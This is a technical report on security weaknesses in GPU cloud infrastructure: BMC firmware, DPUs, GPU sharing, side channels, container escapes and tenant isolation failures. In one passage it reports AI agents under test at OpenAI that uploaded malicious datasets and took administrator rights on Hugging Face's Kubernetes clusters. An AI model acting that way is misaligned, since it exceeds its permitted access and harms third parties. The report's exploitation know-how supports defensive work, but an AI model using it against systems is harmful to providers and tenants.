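Besides replacing firmware, an administrator can use the BMC to turn the server on and off, view its screen and type on its keyboard remotely, and attach a remote file as if it were a local disk. Software reaches the BMC mainly through IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface) or its newer web-based replacement, Redfish.

Nvidia's attack team targeted BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use, to test how much an outsider could do with these powers. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits, which the team found without access to the source code.

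Some of the flaws exposed usernames and passwords. The firmware compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so its response time showed how much of a guess was right. It encrypted the stored passwords but kept the keys next to them, and an API let the team fetch both. Another flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in, which was easier because the firmware lacked standard protections such as loading programs at unpredictable memory addresses.

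The team moved from the BMC to the host by changing the boot options through the remote console, which gave it a command line on the host's operating system without any user's password. Secure Boot, which makes UEFI refuse bootloaders without a trusted signature, was off on this server. The team also found that the BMC could write directly to the motherboard's flash chip, and it used this to turn Secure Boot off. Operators who rely on Secure Boot therefore also depend on the BMC being secure.

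An attacker may not need to restart the host. The slide deck *Lights Out* (2026) lists a 2019 project by Nicolas Looss that read a server's main memory from its BMC.

AMI patched the flaws that Nvidia reported. Nvidia also issued its own vulnerability notices, because the same firmware runs on other companies' servers.

### Passwords that leak before login

Many BMCs are on the public internet, often by accident, although operators are supposed to keep them on a private network. One cause, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, is that the BMC and the host share a network port on many servers, so after a configuration reset the BMC may pick up an address on whatever network that port is connected to.

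An exposed BMC that uses IPMI 2.0 has a weakness that researchers have known about since 2013. During login, the BMC proves that it knows the account's password by sending the value

r = HMAC(password, s)

where HMAC is a one-way function and s is session data that the other side already has. The BMC sends r before the other side has proved anything. An attacker can request r once and disconnect, then compute HMAC for one guess after another on other hardware until a result matches. The BMC never records a failed login.

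Researchers at Lava Labs, which compiled the FORGE list, used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find 36,872 exposed controllers. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that 24,650 of them returned a password hash before login, and that the researchers judged about a third of the hashes crackable from public word lists or predictable factory formats. HD Moore, a co-founder of the network-scanning company runZero, presented a larger scan at the DEF CON security conference in August 2026. It found about 51,000 devices answering IPMI, but the number that gave out a hash was similar, at 23,000 to 25,000. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives a runZero count of 86,000 exposed BMCs, which may include devices that don't answer IPMI.

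Unique factory passwords can still be cracked by brute force. Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU clusters, prints a different password on each chassis, but it always consists of ten capital letters, and the username is always ADMIN. That allows 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, passwords. Lava estimated that eight GPUs, the number in one ordinary node, could try them all in an hour, so anyone who can rent from a GPU cloud can rent the equipment for the search. A US bare-metal GPU provider's published policy permitted testing, and Lava recovered the passwords of both servers it tested. Lava went no further and reported the exposure that day, and the provider closed it.

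One exposed HPE controller had a ransom note on its login page. Help Net Security could not confirm that anyone had encrypted the server's data, but someone had clearly gained enough access to change the page.

### The AMI bypass and its exploitation

SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that AMI's BMC products are in millions of devices, including some from Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia. In March of that year, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login of AMI's MegaRAC firmware.

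The flaw is in Redfish, which MegaRAC can let the server's own operating system use without a password over an internal connection. The firmware identified requests from that connection by an address in the request's header, which the sender can write, so an attacker without a password could supply the expected address and create an administrator account. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* notes that AMI had patched a very similar flaw in 2023, and that it was unclear whether the new one came from an incomplete fix.

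Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server sold for AI work, and in an emulated Asus server. It also confirmed the flaw in an ASRock Rack device by analyzing the code alone. It found about 1,000 instances on the internet that might be vulnerable. An attacker who controls the BMC could install malware, alter firmware, damage the hardware with excess voltage, or put the server in a reboot loop that the operator can't stop remotely.

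In March 2025, Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used CVE-2024-54085. On June 25, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation" (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Federal agencies had until July 16 to fix it or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* entry. CISA's notice confirms that attackers break into BMCs, but it doesn't identify the attackers or victims, so it isn't evidence of an attack on an AI data center.

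Software on the host cannot inspect the BMC, so Eclypsium is fair to argue that a BMC compromise makes antivirus software useless. Its claim that network monitoring also becomes useless is overstated, because operators can watch the BMC's logs and the management network. Eclypsium itself recommends looking for new BMC accounts.

### Supermicro's signature check

An attacker who gets into a BMC usually wants to stay there, which means replacing its firmware. The main obstacle is a digital signature, a number that only the holder of the manufacturer's private key can compute for a given piece of data. Before installing an update, the BMC computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the signed parts of the file and uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the signature matches the hash.

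On Supermicro boards the hash covers certain regions of the file, joined end to end:

h = H(R₁ ‖ R₂ ‖ … ‖ Rₙ)

The firmware file contained the list of signed regions. An attacker with administrative access to the BMC could therefore move the genuine content to unused space, change the list to point there, and put new code where the BMC would run it. Every signed byte was still in the file, so the hash did not change and the check passed.

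Nvidia's team found the original flaw, and Supermicro patched it in January 2025. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025) described how his employer, the firmware security company Binarly, bypassed the fix, and reported a similar flaw on other boards. Supermicro patched again, and Binarly bypassed both new patches. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) attributes part of the trouble to an update that removed checks an earlier one had added. He concludes that the January 2026 patches close the hole, with two reservations. Supermicro had not changed its signing keys, and on one board the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the more protected environment used for the earlier checks, so an attacker with full control of the BMC might be able to bypass them.

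MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (September 2025), the official record of one of the flaws, includes CISA's assessment that no exploitation was known.

### New findings in 2026

In his talk, Moore reported 123 confirmed vulnerabilities, grouped into 35 draft advisories across eight vendors. Most had no patch at the time. Some let an attacker without a password run code on the host.

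The flaw with the widest reach may be in OpenBMC, an open-source project whose firmware runs on Supermicro's newest servers, Nvidia's BlueField DPUs, and machines at Google and other large cloud companies. An attacker who sends an invalid value during login can make OpenBMC use a default key from its own code instead of the user's password. runZero disclosed critical OpenBMC flaws on September 15 in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). Open-source code is easier for outsiders to inspect, but a mistake in it reaches every product that includes it.

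Moore's figures for customers' internal networks are worse than those for the internet. Before his research, an attacker could get into about 12% of the BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password, and the new flaws raised this to about a third. On the internet, the share rose from 8% to 21%. Moore's company sells tools that find such devices, and its customers may not be typical, but the difference is plausible because many operators assume a private network is enough protection.

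AI cloud providers have begun to look for these flaws themselves. In June 2026 Supermicro credited CoreWeave's attack team with finding one that lets someone who already has administrator rights on the BMC run commands on the system beneath its interface. GCVE's *CVE-2026-3820* (2026) lists permanent compromise of the controller as a possible result and records no known exploitation.

### From one BMC to a whole cluster

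Operators of thousands of servers automate the BMCs with a management server, which sends them all the same commands over the management network to install operating systems, update firmware and restart failed nodes. The quickest setup gives every BMC the same password.

Suppose a tenant rents one bare-metal node of a 128-node cluster and has no connection to the management network. Many servers have an internal channel called KCS (Keyboard Controller Style) that lets the host's operating system send commands to its own BMC without a password. The tenant uses this channel to take over the BMC, which is connected to the management network and may be able to reach the other 127 BMCs. If they share a password, the attacker can log in to all of them and take over the hosts through their remote consoles and virtual disks. If they have unique Supermicro factory passwords and leak the value r, the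 attacker can crack the passwords on the rented GPUs. Each search takes half an hour on average, so 127 searches take about 64 hours.

runZero used this kind of route in its demonstration, and remarks that network segmentation "means nothing when the bridge is a PCIe bus", the internal connection between a server's parts. The remark is right about the step from host to BMC, but separating BMCs from one another can still stop the later steps. Switches can be set to let each BMC exchange traffic only with the management server. Network World also recommends turning off KCS where the operator doesn't need it, using a dedicated port for the BMC, and preferring Redfish to IPMI. The last change would remove the password leak, but AMI's exploited flaw was in Redfish.

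An attacker who only wants to cause damage needs to do less. Eclypsium warns that a compromised BMC could send malicious commands to every other vulnerable BMC on its part of the network and keep them all rebooting. In a training cluster, every job on those nodes would lose its work since the last checkpoint, and staff might have to repair each server by hand.

Some providers lack even basic separation. In an audit that began with ordinary tenant access, SemiAnalysis could see information about other customers, partly through BMC networks that providers had left open.

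### The DPU and its default mode

A DPU has its own processor, memory, Linux installation and management port. Providers buy DPUs so that the rules that keep tenants apart are enforced on the card rather than on the host, where a tenant with administrator rights could change them. Nvidia's reference design for GPU clouds includes its BlueField-3 DPUs.

By default, though, BlueField DPUs run in a mode that Nvidia calls host-trusted, which assumes that the host's administrator is on the operator's side. That is usually true in a company's own data center, but in a bare-metal rental the administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrict. An administrator can use RShim, a private connection between the host and the DPU's processor, to restart that processor and install a new operating system on it.

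Nvidia offers an alternative, zero-trust mode, which the operator has to choose. It disables RShim, limits firmware changes from the host, and makes the DPU look like an ordinary network card to the tenant.

SemiAnalysis checked for the RShim connection from inside rented machines at a handful of providers and found it on at least one host. The sample is too small to show how common the mistake is. SemiAnalysis does not report taking over the card, but it argues that a tenant with this access could exploit CVE-2025-23299, a memory flaw in BlueField's management interface. It acknowledges that Nvidia's notice does not link the flaw to RShim. The design risk does not depend on that flaw, because installing software over RShim is a documented feature.

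An altered DPU also stays altered when the operator reinstalls the host, because the card stores its own software. The next tenant would then send all its traffic through a card that the previous tenant had modified.

### Checking what a server runs

A server's checks on its own software start from a root of trust, a hardware component that is assumed to be correct. It might be a separate chip, or a small block inside a processor whose first instructions can't be changed after manufacture. The root of trust checks the main firmware's signature before that firmware runs, and each stage can then check the next.

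A root of trust protects only the boot stages that its chain of checks covers. Ivanov found that a Supermicro board with a root of trust checked only the BMC's bootloader at startup, not the kernel it then loaded, so his modified kernel ran without raising an alarm.

Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors, GPUs and network chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it within the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware. Because it is part of the chip, operators can get it only by buying new chips that include it, not by updating servers already in use. A manufacturer's support for the project does not mean that a particular chip includes it.

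Secure Boot continues the chain on the host, where a bootloader that UEFI has accepted then checks the kernel. Measured boot refuses nothing but keeps a record. Before each component C runs, the one before it sends the component's hash to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which updates a stored value P:

P_new = H(P_old ‖ H(C))

Measured boot records a hash of each startup component in a platform configuration register (PCR). Software cannot set the PCR directly. It can only add another hash, which is combined with everything before it. If an attacker changes the bootloader, the final PCR value changes, and malicious code that runs later can't restore the correct value because that would require reversing the hash function. The record is reliable only if the first component measures the next one correctly, so measured boot also depends on the root of trust.

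In attestation, a management server sends the TPM a fresh random number, and the TPM signs that number together with P. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't replay an answer from before the tampering. The management server then compares P with a reference value for the software that should be running. Every legitimate update changes P, so operators have to keep the reference values current. If they don't add new values, updated servers trigger false alarms, and if they don't remove old ones, the check accepts firmware with known flaws. The AMI firmware that attackers broke into was genuine, so it would have matched its reference value.

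The Open Compute Project (OCP) runs the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program (S.A.F.E.). A vendor has an approved outside firm review its firmware, and the reviewer publishes a short report with the hash of the version it examined. An operator can check that the hash matches the firmware on its servers. The program is voluntary, and a review of one version does not cover the next, which matters because a later update can remove earlier checks, as happened with Supermicro.

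### One node changes hands

Suppose a bare-metal tenant returns a node after altering five things on it: a program on the disk, the bootloader in the EFI system partition, the UEFI code in flash, the BMC's firmware, and the DPU's operating system. The table shows what each defense would do about these changes before the next tenant arrives.

| Step | What it removes or reveals | What gets past it |
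|---|---|---|
| Wiping the disks and reinstalling | The program, and the bootloader if the wipe covers the whole disk | The UEFI, BMC and DPU changes |
| Root of trust | Altered UEFI or BMC code in the parts it checks | Anything that starts after its checks end, such as the BMC kernel on Ivanov's board |
| Secure Boot | The altered bootloader, if the wipe missed it | Altered UEFI code that skips the check, or a BMC that turns Secure Boot off |
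| Measured boot with attestation | Altered UEFI code, and Secure Boot being off | The BMC and DPU changes, unless those parts have attestation of their own |
| Reflashing the firmware | The UEFI, BMC and DPU changes | Parts the operator forgets, and a BMC that only pretends to update |
| Separate management network | Nothing on this node, but it can keep the altered BMC away from the others | All five changes |

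Reflashing is the most thorough measure, but it is least reliable on the BMC, which normally installs its own updates. A compromised BMC could report success and keep the attacker's code. The operator can guard against this by having a separate root of trust write the flash chip, or by checking the chip's contents from outside the BMC afterwards. The operator should also reset the UEFI settings and delete any accounts the tenant created on the BMC, since new firmware may leave both unchanged.

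Guo and Tomlinson warn that if GPU memory is not properly cleared after a job, the next tenant may be able to read the leftover data.

Turning off KCS and putting the DPU in zero-trust mode before the rental begins would make the BMC and DPU changes much harder. This takes little work on one node, but the provider has to do it on every node and confirm it after every reset, which is impractical by hand in a large cluster. SemiAnalysis lists as a bad design providers that have no automation for installing operating systems and firmware, and that pass machines from one tenant to the next instead of setting them up from scratch. At such a provider, the next tenant could get this node with all five changes still on it.

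## Separating customers on shared GPU servers

A bare-metal server has one tenant at a time, so the main danger to that tenant comes from previous tenants. Many customers need much less than a server, and some need only part of a GPU. A small language model that handles a few requests a minute may leave a GPU idle most of the time. Providers therefore put several tenants on one server, or even one GPU, where one tenant can attack another while both are running workloads. How far an attacker can get depends on which hardware and software the tenants share.

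### Ways to divide a GPU

The simplest method is time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the whole GPU. Each program has its own memory addresses, but any one of them can fill the card's memory, and all of them depend on the same driver. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run at the same time, which uses the chip better when each program is small. MPS can divide the GPU's cores among the programs. They still share the caches and memory controllers, according to *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025), so they can slow each other down.

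A hostile customer could also exploit the way MPS runs all its programs in one CUDA context. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for its GPUs, and a context is the driver's record of a running GPU program. If one program makes an illegal memory access, the driver can shut down the whole context, ending everyone else's jobs too. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) describes changes to Nvidia's open-source driver code that end only the faulty program in all nine memory-fault scenarios that the researchers found a program could trigger.

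Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which Nvidia introduced with its Ampere generation, splits a GPU's hardware into partitions called instances. Each instance gets its own cores and its own part of the memory and main cache. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) treats MIG as the practical upper limit on isolation in Nvidia's current products.

Two other methods use VMs. A virtual GPU (vGPU) looks like a separate card to its VM, while a host program called the Virtual GPU Manager divides the physical card among several VMs. In passthrough, the hypervisor gives one VM an entire physical GPU.

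| Method | What it separates | What the customers still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Each program's memory addresses | The whole GPU in turn, its memory capacity, the driver, usually the host's kernel |
| MPS | Memory addresses, and optionally cores | Caches, memory controllers, the CUDA context, the driver, usually the host's kernel |
| MIG | Cores, memory, main cache | Some smaller hardware units; also the driver and host kernel if the customers are in containers |
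| vGPU | Each VM's kernel and driver, and a fixed amount of memory; also cores if MIG is on | The physical GPU, the Virtual GPU Manager, the hypervisor |
| Passthrough to a VM | The whole GPU, the VM's kernel and driver | The hypervisor, the host's processors, sometimes the links between GPUs |
| Bare metal | The whole server during the rental | Networks, storage, management systems, and any firmware changes by earlier tenants |

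MIG's fixed instance sizes waste capacity. *A Multi-Objective Framework for Optimizing GPU-Enabled VM Placement in Cloud Data Centers* (2025) lists six sizes for a 40 GB A100, which has seven compute engines and eight 5 GB memory blocks. The smallest instance has one engine and 5 GB, so a customer whose model needs 6 GB has to take one with one engine and 10 GB. Four of these use all the memory and leave three engines idle. To divide the card differently, the provider has to wait until the instances it wants to change are idle.

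### Data left behind in GPU memory

When programs take turns on a GPU, the GPU has to erase the data each one leaves behind. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that GPUs from four makers did not always do this. The flaw (CVE-2023-4969) was in local memory, a small, fast store next to each group of cores, where programs keep the numbers they are working on. On the affected GPUs, any program that read local memory without writing to it first would find the previous program's data. The attack program needed fewer than ten lines of code and no special privileges, and it worked between containers.

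The security company's researchers tested the attack on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card with 84 groups of cores and 64 KB of local memory in each, or about 5.5 MB in total. An attacker could collect that 5.5 MB each time the victim's program finished a step. A language model with seven billion weights and about 33 layers takes roughly one step per layer, so each query leaked about 181 MB.

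This is much less than the whole model, but it was enough to reconstruct the model's answers. The attacker first collected around 80 MB of weights, which were enough to identify the public model the victim was running, and could then download the rest. A model's last layer computes

s = W h

where W is a table of weights, h is a list of numbers that the model has derived from the conversation so far, and s holds a score for each possible next word. In the test W took up about 128 MB, but h took up only 4 KB and fitted completely into local memory. The attacker could steal h, multiply it by the downloaded W, and read the answer almost as the victim received it. Some words came out twice, were missing, or turned into similar ones.

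The attack has limits. The team replaced one multiplication routine in the victim's software with its own, more typical version. The second stage works only if the victim uses a model whose weights are public. The attacker also has to run on the same GPU as the victim, at the same time. In 2024, Trail of Bits thought cloud providers were unlikely to rent out GPUs in a way that allowed this, but it had no conclusive evidence.

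AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs were affected. Nvidia and Arm said theirs were not, and the team found no leak on the Intel hardware it tested. Imagination released a fix in December 2023. By January 2024, Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 chips but apparently not the M2 MacBook Air.

AMD matters most here because it sells data-center accelerators. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the fix as a new operating mode that clears leftover data between programs and stops them from running in parallel. The mode is off by default, and the loss of speed grows with the number of programs that would otherwise run at once, so the providers that most need the mode also lose the most speed. AMD began to release the necessary drivers in May 2024, and the last listed update for a data-center GPU came in June 2025. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* says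 the same mode addresses a newer finding, CVE-2024-21969, in which a program can read pixel data left in registers, the tiny stores inside the cores. A customer who rents part of an AMD accelerator has reason to ask whether the provider has turned the mode on.

Memory must also be cleared before another program can read it. One open-source driver for AMD GPUs already erased local memory after each job, but it used a separate GPU program to do so, which let an attacker's program get into the queue between the job and the cleanup. Trail of Bits concluded that the GPU must run the job and clear the memory in one uninterruptible step.

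### What neighbors can measure

Customers may learn something about each other even if neither can read the other's memory. Two programs that use the same part of a chip slow each other down, so one can time its own work and infer what the other is doing. This is a side channel. In a covert channel, the two programs cooperate, and one deliberately slows the other to send it a message. A covert channel is useful to an attacker who has already planted code in the victim's partition but can't get data out over the network.

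MIG should prevent most of this because it gives neighbors separate cores and caches. But *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found two channels between MIG instances on Nvidia's GH200, a module that joins a CPU and a GPU.

The GPU in a GH200 can read the CPU's memory directly. If it reads the same 64 KB page often enough (256 times by default), the driver moves that page into the GPU's own memory, which is faster. The reads are counted by a limited number of hardware counters shared across the whole GPU. In one experiment, a program read a page 254 times and stopped, and a second program in a different MIG instance then read many other pages. The first program then read its page twice more, which should have triggered the move. But once the second program had read about 360 to 380 pages, the first program's page usually stayed in CPU memory, because the hardware had discarded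 its count to make room for the others. The second program can therefore send the first a 1 by reading enough pages to displace its count, or a 0 by doing nothing.

The other channel is the driver, which handles requests from every instance. Moving the spy's page takes longer when a neighbor starts a program or allocates memory.

Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues had already found a channel between separate GPUs joined by NVLink, which they described in *NVBleed* (2025).

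| Covert channel | Where sender and receiver must be | Bits per second | Error rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page counters, one group | Two MIG instances of one GH200 | 8,500 | 1.5% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Page counters, two groups | Two MIG instances of one GH200 | 15,500 | About 5% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Driver delays | Two MIG instances of one GH200 | 8,100 | 4% | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
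| Contention on NVLink | Two GPUs joined by NVLink | Over 70,000 | 4.78% | *NVBleed* |

The driver channel worked in only about half of the runs. At 8,500 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 0.03 seconds to send, but a two-terabyte model would take about 60 years. These channels therefore threaten keys and passwords much more than large models.

#### What a spy can learn without help

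*PAGE404* also demonstrates spying on programs that do not cooperate with the spy. Using only driver delays, a spy could tell which of 20 language models a neighbor was running, with up to 94% accuracy. The spy could also tell which of 25 ordinary CPU benchmarks was running, with up to 89% accuracy, so a customer who isn't using the GPU can still leak information.

These results come from controlled conditions, in which the researchers trained and tested the classifier on traces from the same setup. When they trained it on machines at CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on machines at Lambda, accuracy fell to 72%. That is still far better than the 5% from guessing, but a real attacker would face more models, other programs running at once, and other driver versions. The 20 models tested were all small. Much of the signal came from the burst of activity when a model loads, so the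 attacker has to be watching at that moment, and a provider may load a model once and keep it running for days.

The team also estimated the length of a conversation to within 4.6 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word). The test used 20 prompts and a model that processed them one at a time. Commercial services usually process many customers' prompts together, which would make the timing less clear. The estimate also relied on a pattern that appeared as the GPU program shut down, and a service that keeps its model loaded would not show that pattern after each answer.

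Nvidia told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue, because it is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Most of what the team has demonstrated is coarse. The second reason is irrelevant because the attack uses the counters and the driver and does not need a shared NVLink connection. The leak may also become finer. The counters cover 2 MB regions and keep their counts when one program stops and another starts. A spy with a page in the same region as a victim's page could estimate, within about 5%, how often the victim had read its page.

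Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found other gaps in MIG. A 2023 study found that all instances share the last-level TLB, which stores recent address translations, and a 2026 study found leakage between the separate cache partitions. Each new generation of hardware can add a component that MIG does not partition, such as the GH200's page counters.

All the MIG attacks require the attacker to be on the same GPU as the victim. The provider's scheduler assigns customers to GPUs, but an attacker can rent and return instances repeatedly to try to reach the victim's GPU, and earlier studies achieved co-location in ordinary clouds. On the GH200, customers with MIG instances run in containers that share one driver, because Nvidia does not offer vGPU on computers with Arm processors.

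### Escaping a container through Nvidia's toolkit

An attacker who escapes from a container can gain control of the host and the other customers' workloads on it, whereas a side channel reveals only hints about a neighbor. Containers normally can't access the host's hardware, so on Nvidia machines the NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects them to the GPU and the matching driver files. The toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host and processes container images, the packaged files from which containers start. When customers supply their own images, a program with administrator rights is therefore processing untrusted files.

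Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a serious mistake of this kind. The cloud-security company's researchers found it less than a year after they found another, CVE-2024-0132. In the earlier flaw, the toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a malicious image could change where the path led in between. This made the toolkit mount the host's files in the container. Nvidia's first patch, in September 2024, was incomplete, and the company patched the remaining hole, CVE-2025-23359, in February 2025.

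Wiz reported the next flaw, NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266), to Nvidia in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. It involves hooks, which are programs that run at set points while a container starts. One of the toolkit's hooks ran on the host with administrator rights. Hooks of its type inherit environment variables from the container image unless someone configures them not to. These variables are named settings that a program reads at startup, and in Linux they can tell it to load additional code. An image could therefore name a file of its own, and the hook would load and run it as the host's administrator. The attack worked without corrupting memory, because the privileged hook took its settings from an untrusted image.

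Nvidia fixed the flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, in July 2025 with version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, which keeps such settings away from the hook. Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn the hook off. Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025). The share in which one customer could attack another is probably much lower, because many companies run only their own images on their own GPU machines. For these companies, the danger is an image that someone else has tampered with. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* record, CISA listed no known exploitation on July 18, 2025, but that was only a day after Wiz published the details.

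### The SemiAnalysis audit

In 2026, SemiAnalysis found that the same escape still worked at several GPU clouds. From April to July, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth for its ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds. Its testers looked for configuration mistakes and publicly known vulnerabilities, using programs they wrote with the help of AI models. They gave each provider 90 days to fix the problems they found, and they report that none missed the deadline. When a provider was slow or hostile, they told its customers and investors.

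Testers checked for NVIDIAScape with a container image that left a harmless marker if the NVIDIA Container Toolkit's hook ran code from the image. At several providers, the code escaped the container and gained administrator rights on the host, which was itself a VM. The testers did not try to break out of the VM.

#### A shared Kubernetes cluster

The most serious finding concerned a provider that used vCluster, open-source software that gives each customer what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster. The vCluster documentation recommends separate nodes for customers who don't trust each other, but this provider let them share nodes. They also shared the control plane, the central software that records what is running and decides where it runs. While logged in to their own account, the testers could see names and details belonging to other customers.

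Other mistakes made this worse. The cluster's software was more than two years out of date. The provider had not set network rules to stop customers' containers from contacting each other. The kubelet, an agent on each node that starts containers, was reachable from the internet. SemiAnalysis identified three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in that tenant's account. It built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it against a second account that the provider had set up for the test. The method did not depend on anything special about that account.

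One of the provider's customers was a company that serves open AI models to the public. An attacker in that company's position on the network could read users' prompts and might also change the answers. Some programming assistants run commands from a model's answer without asking the user, so an altered answer could make them run malicious commands on the user's computer.

An attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had already shown how dangerous a weak Kubernetes setup can be. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents when they uploaded malicious dataset files that ran code on Hugging Face's servers. Within about 13 hours, the agents had administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters. SemiAnalysis notes that one cluster had no rule to reject containers that asked for special privileges or access to the host's files. It does not know how the agents moved between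 clusters, so it is unclear whether such a rule would have stopped them.

#### Monitoring and storage

Another provider gave customers a web dashboard showing the health of their machines. The testers' dashboard mistakenly showed another customer's machine. After reporting this, the testers looked at how the dashboard fetched its data and found a key that could read every customer's logs and measurements. Only the dashboard's display settings kept customers' data separate, and anyone who used the key directly could bypass those settings.

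The data included project names, how busy each GPU was, how much storage each customer used, and the number of requests to running models. The customers included banks, phone companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. SemiAnalysis does not report seeing model weights or prompts this way, but a competitor or spy could still use the data to learn who was training a model and roughly how large the effort was.

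SemiAnalysis also found storage servers that did not properly check which customer was allowed to open which volume. Some customers could also reach the physical network beneath the virtual one that was supposed to confine them. In other clusters, badly configured InfiniBand keys let the testers see other customers' machines.

#### How far the findings go

SemiAnalysis earns money from research on the companies it rates, and it names few of them. It reports that Azure's Nvidia driver was older than the minimum version it recommends, but it doesn't name the provider behind any of the cross-tenant findings, so outsiders can't check them. For most problems it gives no count, only phrases such as "multiple providers", so readers can't tell how common they are. The sample is not random, because it consists of providers that supplied a cluster for testing, and they might have prepared those clusters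 more or less carefully than usual. One provider blamed a missing security setting on the rush to hand over the machines.

The evidence that the problems exist is stronger. The testers used publicly documented flaws, showed the providers how to reproduce the results, and in several cases checked the fixes.

### Whether a VM is enough

After NVIDIAScape, Wiz advised providers not to rely on containers alone and to put at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, between customers. SemiAnalysis also found VMs much safer than containers, though it still considers VMs on shared hardware a risk if nothing else separates the customers. In its summary, SemiAnalysis claims to have broken out of both containers and VMs, but its detailed account of the toolkit tests describes only escapes that ended inside a VM. The audit shows that an attacker would need another flaw to go further, but not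 how hard that flaw would be to find, because the testers never attacked the VM.

Hypervisors sometimes have flaws that let a customer break out of a VM. In March 2025, Broadcom patched one in VMware's products (CVE-2025-22224) that let someone with administrator rights inside a VM run code on the host. Customers who rent a VM usually have those rights, and attackers were already using the flaw. Many GPU clouds use other hypervisors, which this flaw did not affect but which may have similar flaws.

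Sharing a GPU among VMs also adds the Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host and takes requests from every VM. In July 2025, Nvidia patched a flaw (CVE-2025-23283) that let a malicious VM overwrite part of the manager's memory and possibly run code there. Passthrough doesn't need the manager, because the VM's own driver communicates directly with the card.

VMs don't block all side channels. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite MIGraine, a study that found leaks between MIG instances even when each belonged to a separate vGPU. *NVBleed* found that NVLink activity was visible between VMs on Google Cloud. A spy in one VM could identify which 3D character a neighbor was drawing in Blender, a graphics program, with an F1 score above 88% (F1 combines how many identifications are right with how many cases the spy catches). The spy and victim use different GPUs, so passthrough alone would not prevent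 the attack. The paper suggests limiting customers' access to NVLink's activity counters and making the GPU's clock less precise.

Rowhammer is another risk for customers who share a card with vulnerable memory, and it does not need a flaw in the hypervisor.

Several of the audit's worst findings required no escape from a customer's environment. An attacker could have used the monitoring key or exploited the storage mistakes even if every customer had been in a VM. A VM protects the host and the other customers on it, but shared services need their own access checks.

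The cost of stronger separation depends mostly on the size of the job. With MIG, seven customers who each need one-seventh of an A100 and less than 5 GB of memory can share one card. If each gets a VM with a whole GPU instead, the provider needs seven cards, each about 86% idle. For a customer training on 1,024 GPUs, whole GPUs cost nothing extra because the job fills them anyway. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading AI developers go further and rent bare-metal clusters, often giving the provider read-only access to their systems.

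Small models and occasional requests are the difficult cases. A MIG instance inside a VM keeps most of the savings from sharing and gives each customer a separate kernel and driver, but the provider has to trust the Virtual GPU Manager and accept some leakage. Alternatively, the provider can let containers share a GPU only if they belong to the same customer. A container could still attack another, but both would belong to the same customer, and the provider would waste only the unfilled part of each customer's last card.

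## High-speed networks between accelerators

A customer who rents whole servers avoids the risks of sharing a GPU, but those servers usually share a network with other customers' servers. In a training cluster, the network carries gradients, checkpoints and training data, and most of this traffic moves by remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, the network card does work that the operating system handles in ordinary networking, including controlling who may read or write a piece of memory. The card checks access by comparing a few short numbers, and researchers have shown that an outsider can often guess them.

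### How RDMA works

Suppose a program on node A has to put part of its gradient into the memory of node B during an all-reduce. Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, break the process into many small steps, which come down to these:

1. The program on B registers a region of memory with B's network card. The card returns a 32-bit number, the remote key or rkey, which other machines need in order to access the region.
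2. Each program creates a queue pair, which is its end of the RDMA connection, and its card assigns the queue pair a 24-bit number.
3. Over an ordinary network connection, the programs exchange their queue pair numbers, the region's address, the rkey, and the number from which each will start counting packets.
4. The program on A places a write request in its queue and signals its card.
5. A's card copies the data out of memory and sends it.
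6. B's card checks the packets and writes the data into the region.

The operating systems help with the setup, but they take no part in steps 4 to 6, which a training job may repeat millions of times. B's processors get no signal that data has arrived unless A's program sends one. With Nvidia's GPUDirect, a network card can also read and write GPU memory directly.

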